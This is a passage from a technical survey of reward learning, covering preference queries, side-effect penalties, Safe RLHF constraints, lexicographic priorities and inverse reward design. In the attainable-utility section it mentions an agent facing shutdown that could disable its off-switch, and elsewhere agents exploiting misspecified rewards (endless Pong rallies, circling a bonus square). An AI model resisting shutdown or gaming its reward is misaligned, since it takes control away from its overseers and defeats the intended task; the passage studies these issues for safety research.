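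In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and co-authors recommend maximising the expected information, also called mutual information, instead. This is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the weights. The remaining uncertainty is large when a person would struggle to choose, so questions that are both informative and easy to answer score highest. "A or B" scores higher than "C or D", although volume removal ranks them the other way round. The best first question is "A or C", which neither of the designer's original answers covered.

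Choosing each question this carefully takes time. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, found that a person had to wait an average of 79 seconds per question in the driving simulator and 177 seconds in a game about landing a spacecraft. They cut this to about 5 and 4 seconds by choosing ten questions at once, but the program then picks the tenth question without knowing the answers to the other nine. This makes their guarantee loose. To be sure of removing 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, batches of ten may need thirty times as many questions as that strategy, because the proof assumes that nine questions in each batch are useless.

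A batch should also not contain the same question twice, and that is less obvious than it sounds. "A or D" and "D or C" show the designer different runs, but both ask whether two parcels are worth one breakage, so a weighted sum cannot tell them apart. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh avoid such repeats with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of unlike items. For two questions with information scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity *s*, the probability of choosing both is proportional to

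q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

which is zero when the questions are the same. They tested this on 100 simulated users per task, who always answered truthfully. It learned the weights faster than the other ways of building a batch in four of five tasks, and took around 3 seconds per question.

Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions each about driving. Most ended up with similar weights, but one person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another accepted some collisions as near misses if the car kept its speed. The method could therefore detect real differences in how people trade off safety. Seventy questions were enough for the car to drive sensibly, but the researchers had fixed its speed and let the program control only the steering, so this demonstration gives little evidence about whether the weights captured the right trade-off between speed and collisions.

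Even with well-chosen questions, yes-or-no answers give little information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) start from demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. For the delivery robot, comparing C with D can set an upper limit on *b*, which a demonstration of B does not.

### Designing the environment as well

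The questions the program can ask also depend on what the robot can do in its surroundings. Run B is best at both *b* = 1.8 and *b* = 50, so the designer has nothing to compare until the blocked corridor rules it out. The best runs are then A and C, and her choice between them helps to determine *b*.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, automate this idea:

1. The program draws many weight vectors from its current probabilities and keeps a few that point in very different directions.
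2. For each one, it works out the best trajectory in a given environment.
3. It finds the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information.
4. It repeats this in other simulated environments, for example with grass in place of gravel, and shows the person the best pair it has found.

In simulation, they measured the correlation between the true and learned returns over a grid of possible feature totals. It reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food through streets with different surfaces. For a version that used a fixed environment and explored around the best policy for its average weights, the correlation levelled off at around 0.6.

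In a subsequent test, 25 people answered six questions per task with each method. CRED's median correlation was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the street task. The better of two alternatives, which showed random runs in random environments, reached 0.75 and 0.57. People also found CRED's questions easier to answer, which matters because the random runs had been competitive on the street task in simulation.

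But the researchers told participants to keep the cup away from electronics, so the participants were not expressing their own preferences. The researchers also chose the "true" weights, −2 for passing over electronics and −1 for trajectory length, though nothing in the instruction implies a ratio of 2 to 1. An error in that ratio would also barely change the correlation. If all the features vary equally widely, a reward that gives length half its proper weight still has a correlation of 0.98 with the true one. The study therefore shows that six good questions can reveal what a person wants to avoid, but it is much weaker evidence that they reveal how much longer a trajectory she would accept to avoid it.

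### Scores as a regression

When people give each run a number instead of comparing runs, the weights can come from ordinary regression. Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor analysed this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021). Their agent receives one number at the end of each episode, the sum of its rewards plus some noise. The features are the number of times it took each action in each state, and the unknown weights are the rewards for doing so. The program looks for the weights with the smallest squared error:

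minimise Σ (score − w·Φ)² + λ‖w‖²

The last term keeps the weights small while there are few scores. Efroni and co-authors prove that the agent's total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the agent also has to learn how the environment works.

The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, episodes of a fixed length, and scores that equal the true return on average. It concerns regret, so the learned rewards can remain wrong for actions that a good policy seldom takes.

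Scores from people are unlikely to meet the condition about averages. Suppose the designer's private scores for A, B, C and D are exactly their returns, 6.4, 7, 6 and 6.2, but the form accepts only whole numbers. She enters 6, 7, 6 and 6. Without the λ term, the regression gives weights of 1 and −2. These reproduce all four entered scores exactly, so no one could tell from the fit that the estimate of *b* is 2 instead of 1.8. The learned reward also treats A, C and D as equally good, although she would have ranked A above D and D above C.

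A scale with a different zero or spacing is less of a problem. If the designer's scores are a linear function of the returns, adding a constant to the regression recovers the correct ratio of weights. If she is reluctant to score below 5 or above 9, the relationship is no longer linear and the ratio may be wrong. Comparisons between trajectories avoid this problem because they don't depend on her scale.

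### Rewards without named features

All of these methods require someone to choose the features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues removed that requirement by training a neural network to predict a reward from what the agent observes and does at each step. The sum of the predicted rewards over a short clip replaces w·Φ in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss is still cross-entropy. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so an answer is never certain, however large the difference in return.

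People compared clips of one or two seconds while the agent trained. With about 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well on many tasks as robots trained on the real reward. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for Atari games. With about 900, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour whose reward is hard to write down. To choose the clips, they trained several networks and picked pairs on which the networks disagreed, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

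For the delivery robot, such a network could learn that a vase matters more than a mug even if the log records only "objects broken". But the designer could no longer look up *b*. She would have to construct pairs of runs that differ by one breakage or one parcel and compare the predicted returns. She would also have to test in different places, because the ratio might be 1.8 in the hallway and 0.5 in the kitchen.

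An experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows how a trade-off can go wrong unnoticed. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. If the reward had been a weighted sum of two named features, points scored and points lost, the designer could have seen a near-zero weight on points scored before training the agent.

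*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) keeps the chosen features but lets the reward vary nonlinearly with them. The designer can still plot how the reward changes with breakages, but there is no longer a single exchange rate between features.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and instructions compared

Another approach keeps the named objectives and uses neural networks to produce the behaviour. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a single household-robot policy that takes the weights as an input, much as Lu and colleagues did. The robot searches for an object in a simulated house, with five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. Fitting the policy to a new user then requires finding five weights but no retraining.

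Hwang and colleagues compared three ways of finding the weights. The program can use a demonstration, looking for the weights under which the policy would most likely have taken the same actions. It can also fit the Bradley-Terry model to people's comparisons of runs. In the third method, ChatGPT proposes weights based on a written instruction, such as a request not to wake a sleeping child. They also let people compare small groups of runs with similar priorities within each group, which makes the difference between groups easier to see.

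They measured success by the cosine similarity between the learned weights and weights that human experts had chosen for five scenarios. Cosine similarity is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction. They also showed people pairs of runs and measured how often people preferred the run made for the scenario in question, as a fraction that would be 0.5 if people were guessing.

| Input | Number of inputs | Cosine similarity | Win rate |
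|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Comparisons of single runs | 50 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons of single runs | 500 | 0.90 | not tested |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Written instruction, with reasoning | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Group comparisons did best on both measures, but a high similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are accurate. In the examples that Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT, the weights for a scenario with one priority are 0.6 for that objective and 0.1 for each of the other four. Equal weights have a similarity of 0.71 to that vector, the same as the result from a demonstration. Putting all the weight on the right objective scores 0.95, higher than any method in the table. If the experts' weights were similar to these, a high score mostly shows that a method found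 the user's top priority, and the exchange rates between objectives could still be far off.

The written instructions also have a problem familiar from decision analysis, which is that the prompt describes the objectives in words, without their units or ranges. Before weighting, each time step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and each nearby spot that the robot can't reach subtracts 0.005 when the safety penalty applies. With weights of 0.1 on time and 0.6 on safety, the robot would take three extra steps to avoid one such spot. Neither the parent of the sleeping child nor ChatGPT could have known they were making this trade.

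## Penalties, constraints and strict priorities beside a main task, from 2013

A weighted sum lets gains on the main task make up for losses on a side objective. Designers often want something else, such as a limit on breakages or a rule that safety comes before deliveries. In 2013 Diederik Roijers and co-authors surveyed another option, in which a program computes a set of policies with different trade-offs and people choose among them. These methods rest on different assumptions about what the designer wants.

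### A penalty for side effects

A penalty on breakages works only if the designer thought of breakages. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted to penalise side effects that nobody has listed. They reasoned that harmful side effects usually take options away. A broken machine gets in the way of every goal that needs the machine, including the goal the designers should have specified. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well it could do on them:

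R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the main task and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary reward *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Suppose a robot has one auxiliary reward and could get a return of 50 on it after standing still, but only 45 after knocking over a vase. The penalty for knocking over the vase is then λ × 5/50, or 0.1λ.

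Because of the absolute value, the agent is also penalized for becoming more able to earn auxiliary reward. This is deliberate, because an agent that faces shutdown can earn more auxiliary reward if it disables its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that.

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly R might be misspecified. On that reading, λ combines how much the designer minds side effects with how far she trusts her own reward, whereas the delivery robot's *b* is just the number of parcels a breakage is worth.

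If λ is too large, the agent stops doing its job. In most of their small grid worlds, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ended the episode. It could then collect no auxiliary rewards, so the penalty was exactly λ and reaching the goal gave a total of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never went there. They suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for staying able to do other tasks later, and they choose the highest coefficient that still lets it complete the current one. This rule is easy to apply, but it puts finishing the task before avoiding any side effect, and avoiding side effects before finishing quickly or well.

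*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of games in which patterns of cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Its reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them. The single auxiliary reward came from a neural network that had learned to compress random views of the game into one number. The researchers raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

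| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Removing cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Creating cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

They also tried a cruder penalty on any change from the starting grid. It prevented more side effects in the second and third tasks, but in the last task, where the grid changes by itself, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. On the easy task, raising λ to 0.5 made the AUP agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The researchers tuned their settings on that task and used them on the others. Nobody had to specify how much reward an undisturbed green pattern was worth.

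### Learning the coefficient

A program can also search for the coefficient itself. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, consider auxiliary rewards that a designer adds as hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. A bad hint can ruin the behaviour, so they train in two loops:

1. The inner loop trains a policy on a blend, φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s)·(main reward) + φ₃(s)·(auxiliary reward).
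2. The outer loop measures how much main reward the trained policy collects, and adjusts the three φ functions to increase it.

The outer loop's update depends on how a small change in the blend would change the trained policy. Retraining for every possible change would take far too long, so Gupta and colleagues estimate the effect from the derivatives at the point where the inner training converged. They also favour blends that work with a low discount factor, because these give the agent quick feedback on whether an action was good.

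In one test, an agent balanced a pole for up to 500 steps, with a bonus for copying a policy known to be bad. Simply adding the bonus to the main reward gave an average score of 9, while the two-level method scored 476. When the bonus was for copying a good policy, the two-level method scored only slightly lower than simple addition, 487 against 499. In a grid world, the goal was worth 100 and the centre square 50 per visit, which rewards an agent for circling the centre forever. The method learned to penalise entering the centre.

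The outer loop represents the designer's intent only if the main reward contains everything she cares about. That is reasonable to assume for hints, but she cares about the delivery robot's breakages in their own right. If the outer loop counts only parcels, it will select a *b* below 1.5, because any such value yields run A, which delivers ten parcels but breaks two objects. To prevent this, the designer has to include breakages in the outer objective, which requires the exchange rate between parcels and breakages that she was hoping to learn.

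The same question arises in one of the paper's experiments. A simulated running robot gets its main reward for moving forward and an auxiliary penalty for the force it applies to its joints. When the researchers quadrupled this penalty, only the two versions of their method made progress. But an engineer might quadruple the penalty because she wants a gentler robot, and the outer loop could undo her change.

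### A limit instead of a weight

Some designers find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how heavily to penalise each unit of it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a language model, with helpfulness as the main task and harmlessness as the side objective. Paid annotators ranked pairs of responses separately for each, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

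The researchers used these answers to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. Both use the Bradley-Terry model, but the cost model is also trained on the safety labels, which push its output above 0 for harmful responses and below 0 for safe ones. A limit on harm needs this fixed zero point, which comparisons alone can't supply because adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the comparisons.

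Training then maximises the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a limit. In practice, the program trains the language model on

R − λ·C

where λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that moves during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, gives the update explicitly:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

Here α is a step size. The weight on harm rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it. By contrast, OpenAI fitted fixed safety weights in 2024 before using them to train its models.

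After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also rated the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4, which judged the responses, still rated them below those of Safe RLHF. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same optimum, so the advantage may come from the path training took, or from the best fixed weight lying between the values tested.

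The researchers originally wanted every response to meet the limit, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average meet it. Suppose the delivery robot's designer allows one breakage. If the limit applies to each run, the best choice is D, with 8 parcels. If it applies to the average, the robot does better by choosing A and B equally often. It then averages 8.5 parcels and one breakage, but half the shifts end with two broken objects. The multiplier settles at 1.5, where A and B have the same return.

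*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to keep even its average cost within the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 paper's method replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and another method constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

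When the surroundings change, a limit also keeps the average damage constant and lets the exchange rate move, while a fixed weight keeps the exchange rate constant and lets the damage change. When the blocked corridor rules out B, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2 to keep average breakages at one. A robot with a fixed *b* of 1.8 switches to A and breaks two objects. A designer who has only said "one breakage is acceptable" has not indicated which response she wants.

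### Strict priority

Under a strict priority, the designer compares two runs on the more important objective and looks at the other only to break a tie. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way. No real-valued reward can represent them if both objectives can take any value on a continuous scale. If safety has priority over delivery, each level of safety would need its own separate stretch of the number line, from the worst delivery result to the best. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many levels of safety.

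If breakages are counted in whole numbers and a run has at most ten parcels, *b* = 11 puts any four runs in the right order. The penalty still differs from a strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. A designer with a strict priority would give up all ten parcels to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakage, but a robot with *b* = 11 would give up only about a hundredth of a parcel.

Few people are that strict, so Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, let small differences count as ties. Each objective *i* has a reward rᵢ, a threshold εᵢ and a reliability αᵢ, and the chance that option 1 is clearly better on that objective is

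Pᵢ(1 better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·(rᵢ(1) − rᵢ(2) − εᵢ)))

With two objectives, the chance of preferring option 1 overall is P₁(1 better) + P₁(tie) × P₂(1 better). The program fits the rewards and thresholds to people's comparisons and infers which objective comes first.

In a simulation of cancer treatment, the first priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or more, and the second was to shrink the tumour. After 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, the method predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly, while a single reward learned from the same answers predicted 89.1%. The researchers generated the answers with their own two-level model, so the method's accuracy is less surprising than that of the single reward, which missed the priority altogether but was only about three percentage points less accurate.

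They then studied about 2.5 million preferences implied by liver allocations in the United States in 2019. With a single reward, each extra day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of extra benefit from the transplant, however large the difference in need. In the lexicographic model, extra benefit could make up for a difference in need of up to about 65 days, but almost never for more.

These thresholds can produce circular preferences. Suppose the second of three patients has 40 days more need and 150 days less benefit than the first, and the third differs from the second by the same amounts. The fitted model gives a 59% probability that the system prefers the first patient to the second, and the same probability that it prefers the second to the third, but a 55% probability that it prefers the third to the first. No single reward can reproduce this pattern under the Bradley-Terry model.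 It is unclear whether anyone would endorse these preferences. The American system offers organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians then accept or refuse them taking benefit into account, so the priority for need may reflect the order of the procedure as much as anyone's values.

### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

Run D is a sensible compromise because it delivers more than B and breaks less than A. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other run is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Together, the Pareto optimal runs form the Pareto frontier. But no value of *b* makes D the best run, which is why the designer's clumsy demonstration of it was hard to interpret.

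D always loses because choosing A and B equally often gives 8.5 parcels for one breakage, and D delivers only 8. This mixture beats D at every *b*, and its return is the average of A's and B's, so at least one of those two must also beat D. A frontier with such a dent is called non-convex. More feedback can't help, because the robot would skip D even if it knew the designer's best-fitting *b* exactly.

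*Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) shows how competition between objectives creates these dents. In its toy example, effort on one objective reduces success on the other. At full competition, efforts e₁ and e₂ give scores of e₁(1 − e₂) and e₂(1 − e₁). Full effort on one objective and none on the other scores 1 and 0, a total of 1, while half effort on both scores 0.25 each, a total of 0.5. Adding the scores therefore favours achieving either objective alone, when the designer may have wanted both.

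They replace the sum with a power mean, ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ)/2)^(1/p). With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and lower values give more influence to whichever objective is scoring worse. At *p* = 0 it becomes √(x₁x₂), which is 0 for the one-sided solution and 0.25 for the compromise. The designer no longer has to set weights, but she must choose *p* and decide what counts as 0 and as 1 on each objective. As with swing weights, a badly chosen range would distort the result.

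### Keeping the objectives separate

Another response is to learn a separate reward for each objective and choose the trade-off between them later. In Pb-MORL, the method from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), a teacher sees two clips and a set of weights and says which clip is better under those weights. The program fits one reward per objective by putting their weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula. It then trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, as Hwang and colleagues did for their household robot.

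Mu and colleagues found that, averaged over many weights, the policy did about as well on three small benchmark games as one trained on the true rewards. In simulations of energy storage and highway driving, it did better than the one trained on the true rewards. The learned rewards must have been easier to train on, since they can't have been more accurate than the true ones.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards, and it gave 3,000 answers in each round of feedback. A human teacher would have to judge which clip is better if speed counts for 0.37 and safety for 0.63, without knowing the units of either. The method also takes the weights as given, so it learns the objectives but not how the designer would trade them off. Mu and colleagues prove that preferences comparing policies on one objective at a time can recover a non-convex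 frontier, but the algorithm in their experiments optimises weighted sums and would still miss run D.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns from several teachers who disagree, for example one who wants a robot to run fast and one who wants it to save energy. It learns a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons, then trains six policies, each with its own weights on the teachers. It adjusts those weights during training to spread the policies along the frontier, but never learns them from feedback. It outputs all six policies, and each person picks one.

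Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a simulated lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Pooling all the feedback into one reward model, or averaging the teachers' rewards, produced almost no progress. LEMUR came closest to agents trained on the teachers' true rewards. Its six policies covered the range of trade-offs much better than Pb-MORL's on one of the running robots and about equally well elsewhere. The researchers also used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well each learned reward ranked whole trajectories. The coefficient is 1 when the ranking agrees perfectly with the teacher's and −1 when it is completely reversed. It was 0.86 and 0.90 for the running robots but only 0.35 for the drawer.

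The comparison with single-policy methods favors the set of policies, because the researchers counted, for each teacher, the return of whichever policy in the set served that teacher best. The fast runner could satisfy one teacher and the slow runner the other, but a robot that has to serve both at once can run only one policy at a time. In a small trial with human feedback, two teachers from the research team gave 200 answers each in under half an hour. One of the resulting policies was a visible compromise between fast and calm movement, but the researchers still had to choose it themselves.

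*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher call two trajectories incomparable, as well as preferring one or judging them equal. In its model, this answer is more likely the more the objectives conflict. If the delivery robot's designer can't choose between A and B, a program that records this as "equally good" will infer that *b* is exactly 1.5. Recording "incomparable" avoids this false precision but makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model with sensible behaviour at the extremes has a convex loss, so fitting can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

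### The case for a single reward

Defenders of a single reward can answer much of this. Somebody has to choose one policy to run, and that choice settles the trade-off even if nobody writes the weights down. If a designer's preferences fit a weighted sum, picking B over A from a set of policies reveals that *b* is above 1.5. Strict priorities break von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that some gamble between the best and worst options is as good as the middle one. A designer who truly held them could never send the robot out, since every delivery carries some risk of a breakage. The defenders' argument is weakest on another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the designer can always compare two options. Drago and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned it, and several teachers who disagree may have no shared preference to represent.

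The dent in the frontier is a problem for this particular sum because it subtracts the same amount for every breakage. The designer in the earlier example barely minds one breakage but is furious at a second. If the reward subtracts 0.5 for the first breakage and 4 for the second, A scores 5.5, B scores 7 and D scores 7.5. This makes D the best run, and the reward is still a weighted sum, with one more feature.

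But the program needs a source for the extra feature, and the feedback may not show that the feature is missing. This designer prefers B to A and D to C, as does the designer whose *b* is 1.8. From those two answers alone, a program can't determine that one designer wants run D and the other wants run B.

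## Why feedback leaves the weights undetermined, from 2017

Writing the weights by hand doesn't remove these ambiguities, because a designer chooses them with particular situations in mind and tests them only there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never expected lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and the robot may drive straight through it.

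### Written weights as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own standards, in the environment they have in mind. If *w* stands for the intended weights and *w̃* for the written ones, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·Φ̃)

Here Φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that follows *w̃* in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The written weights matter only through the behaviour they produce. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of intended weights:

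P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·Φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each reward, so the researchers approximate it. In one approximation, the robot computes how it would behave under the written reward in the original environment, then treats that behaviour as expert demonstrations.

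Suppose the delivery robot's designer writes *b* = 4 for a hallway where all four runs are possible. Suppose also that her intended value must be 1, 2 or 4, that she could have written any of the three, that β is 1, and that the robot always takes the best run.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she writes anything | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance that she would write 4 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
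| After she writes 4 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

If Alice had written 2 instead, the last row would be the same, because the robot chooses run B with either value. Any penalty for lava would also have produced the same behaviour on her lawns, so her reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

To plan the robot's actions under this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weight vectors from the probabilities and choose the trajectory whose worst return over the sample is highest. They found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step, because then no single vector has to assign a low reward to every kind of terrain.

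Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a blocked corridor leaves only A, C and D. If the robot scores each run by its return, the worst case is always *b* = 4, and the robot picks C. If it scores each run by how much the return exceeds A's, the worst case for C and D is *b* = 1, and the robot picks A. If the reference is D, it picks D. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average features from the original environment worked best. With that reference, a robot in doubt tries to do what it would have done in the original environment.

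In their grid worlds, the original maps had no lava and the new ones had 5% lava. Robots that planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. The task was much harder when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The researchers acknowledge that caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. No people took part, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of errors the formula assumes.

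### A separate reward for each environment

If written weights are only evidence about behaviour, the designer doesn't need one set that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a different reward for each environment. Their program multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards and plans with the average of the resulting distribution over weights.

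The delivery robot's designer can set *b* to any value above 1.5, say 3, for the open hallway and get run B. She can set it to any value below 2, say 1, for the blocked corridor and get run A. Both numbers are wrong, but if her choices are reliable, together they place *b* between 1.5 and 2. In the usual approach, she would adjust a single number until it worked in both places.

Ratner and colleagues tested this in two studies. In one, 30 people adjusted sliders for five small grid maps. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51% less time than writing a joint one and led to 70% less regret in new environments. People also rated writing separate rewards 85% higher for ease of use. Separate rewards still led to less regret when the researchers treated the joint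 reward as evidence too, so the gain didn't come only from the Bayesian inference.

In follow-up studies, the method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. People took longer on maps where few rewards produced the right behaviour, but those maps led to lower regret because they narrowed down the reward more.

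The researchers showed participants the desired trajectory, so participants didn't have to decide how close to a vase the arm should pass. The studies therefore show that people can reproduce a given trade-off more easily piece by piece, but not that working this way helps them decide what trade-off they want.

### What unlimited data would settle

More environments and more answers narrow the range of possible weights, but some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues work out how much by identifying which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged.

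One such change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It gives every state *s* a number h(s) and changes the reward for a step from *s* to *s′* to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

Over a complete run, the additions cancel except for the one for the starting state. For example, let h be the number of parcels the robot is carrying, and ignore discounting. The robot now earns 1 for picking up a parcel and nothing for delivering it. If it always finishes empty-handed, every complete run has the same return as before, so comparing complete runs cannot distinguish the two rewards. Comparing fragments could, if one of them ended just after a pick-up.

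Another change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose crossing a bumpy ramp breaks an object one time in ten. The intended penalty of 1.8 per breakage then averages 0.18 per crossing. An expert would behave the same way under a reward that subtracts 0.18 for every crossing and nothing for breakages. But in a building where the ramp breaks something half the time, the intended penalty averages 0.9 per crossing, while the learned penalty is still 0.18. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on where a step leads, expert behaviour in one environment puts no limit on an action's average reward in another environment where its outcome probabilities differ. Comparisons of runs don't have this particular problem, because the person sees what broke.

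The table shows what several kinds of data leave open, apart from rewards for steps that can never happen.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with h = 0 at the start |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same h at every starting state |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments | None |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rescaling, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zeros at zero |
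| Behaviour of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the expert visits |

A designer who makes mistakes reveals more about the weights than one who doesn't. If she never errs, "B over A" shows only that *b* is above 1.5, however many times she repeats the comparison. If she errs as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, she chooses B about 65% of the time, which means that B's return is 0.6 higher than A's and *b* is 1.8. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of her errors, and people don't follow the model exactly.

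The reward can change in many more ways without affecting optimal behaviour than without affecting comparisons. A new reward has the same optimal policies if, after shaping, the best action in every state earns zero on average and every other action earns less. How much less doesn't matter, so a demonstration of B sets no upper limit on *b*. In a fixed environment, most of these kinds of data are still enough to find an optimal policy. The exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes are uncertain, as in the earlier example of the car that might crash.

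*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that adding a constant to every step's reward is safe only if the length of the runs is controlled. Otherwise, a robot that earned an extra 0.01 per second could increase its total reward by taking longer. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), econometrics and machine learning each have a convention for picking one reward from those that fit an expert's behaviour. Using either convention gives a unique answer, but that isn't evidence that the answer is right.

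### Features that move together

A weighted sum has its own version of this problem. Suppose the robot's log also counts loud noises, and in every run the designer compares, each breakage makes one loud noise. With a penalty *b* per breakage and *c* per noise, the return is

parcels − b·breakages − c·noises = parcels − (b + c)·breakages

so her answers can determine only *b* + *c*. If she cares about breakages at 1.8 each and doesn't mind noise, the data fit *b* = 1.8 and *c* = 0, but also *b* = 0 and *c* = 1.8. A Bradley-Terry fit that starts with both at zero changes them by the same amount at every step, so it ends with 0.9 each.

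This reward ranks every run correctly in the original building. Once the building has carpet, objects break silently. Run A then has a learned return of 10 − 2 × 0.9 = 8.2, so the robot chooses it over B and breaks two objects. The robot will also make detours to avoid a noisy but harmless lift. Correlated rewards cause a separate problem in the training update, even when the weights are right.

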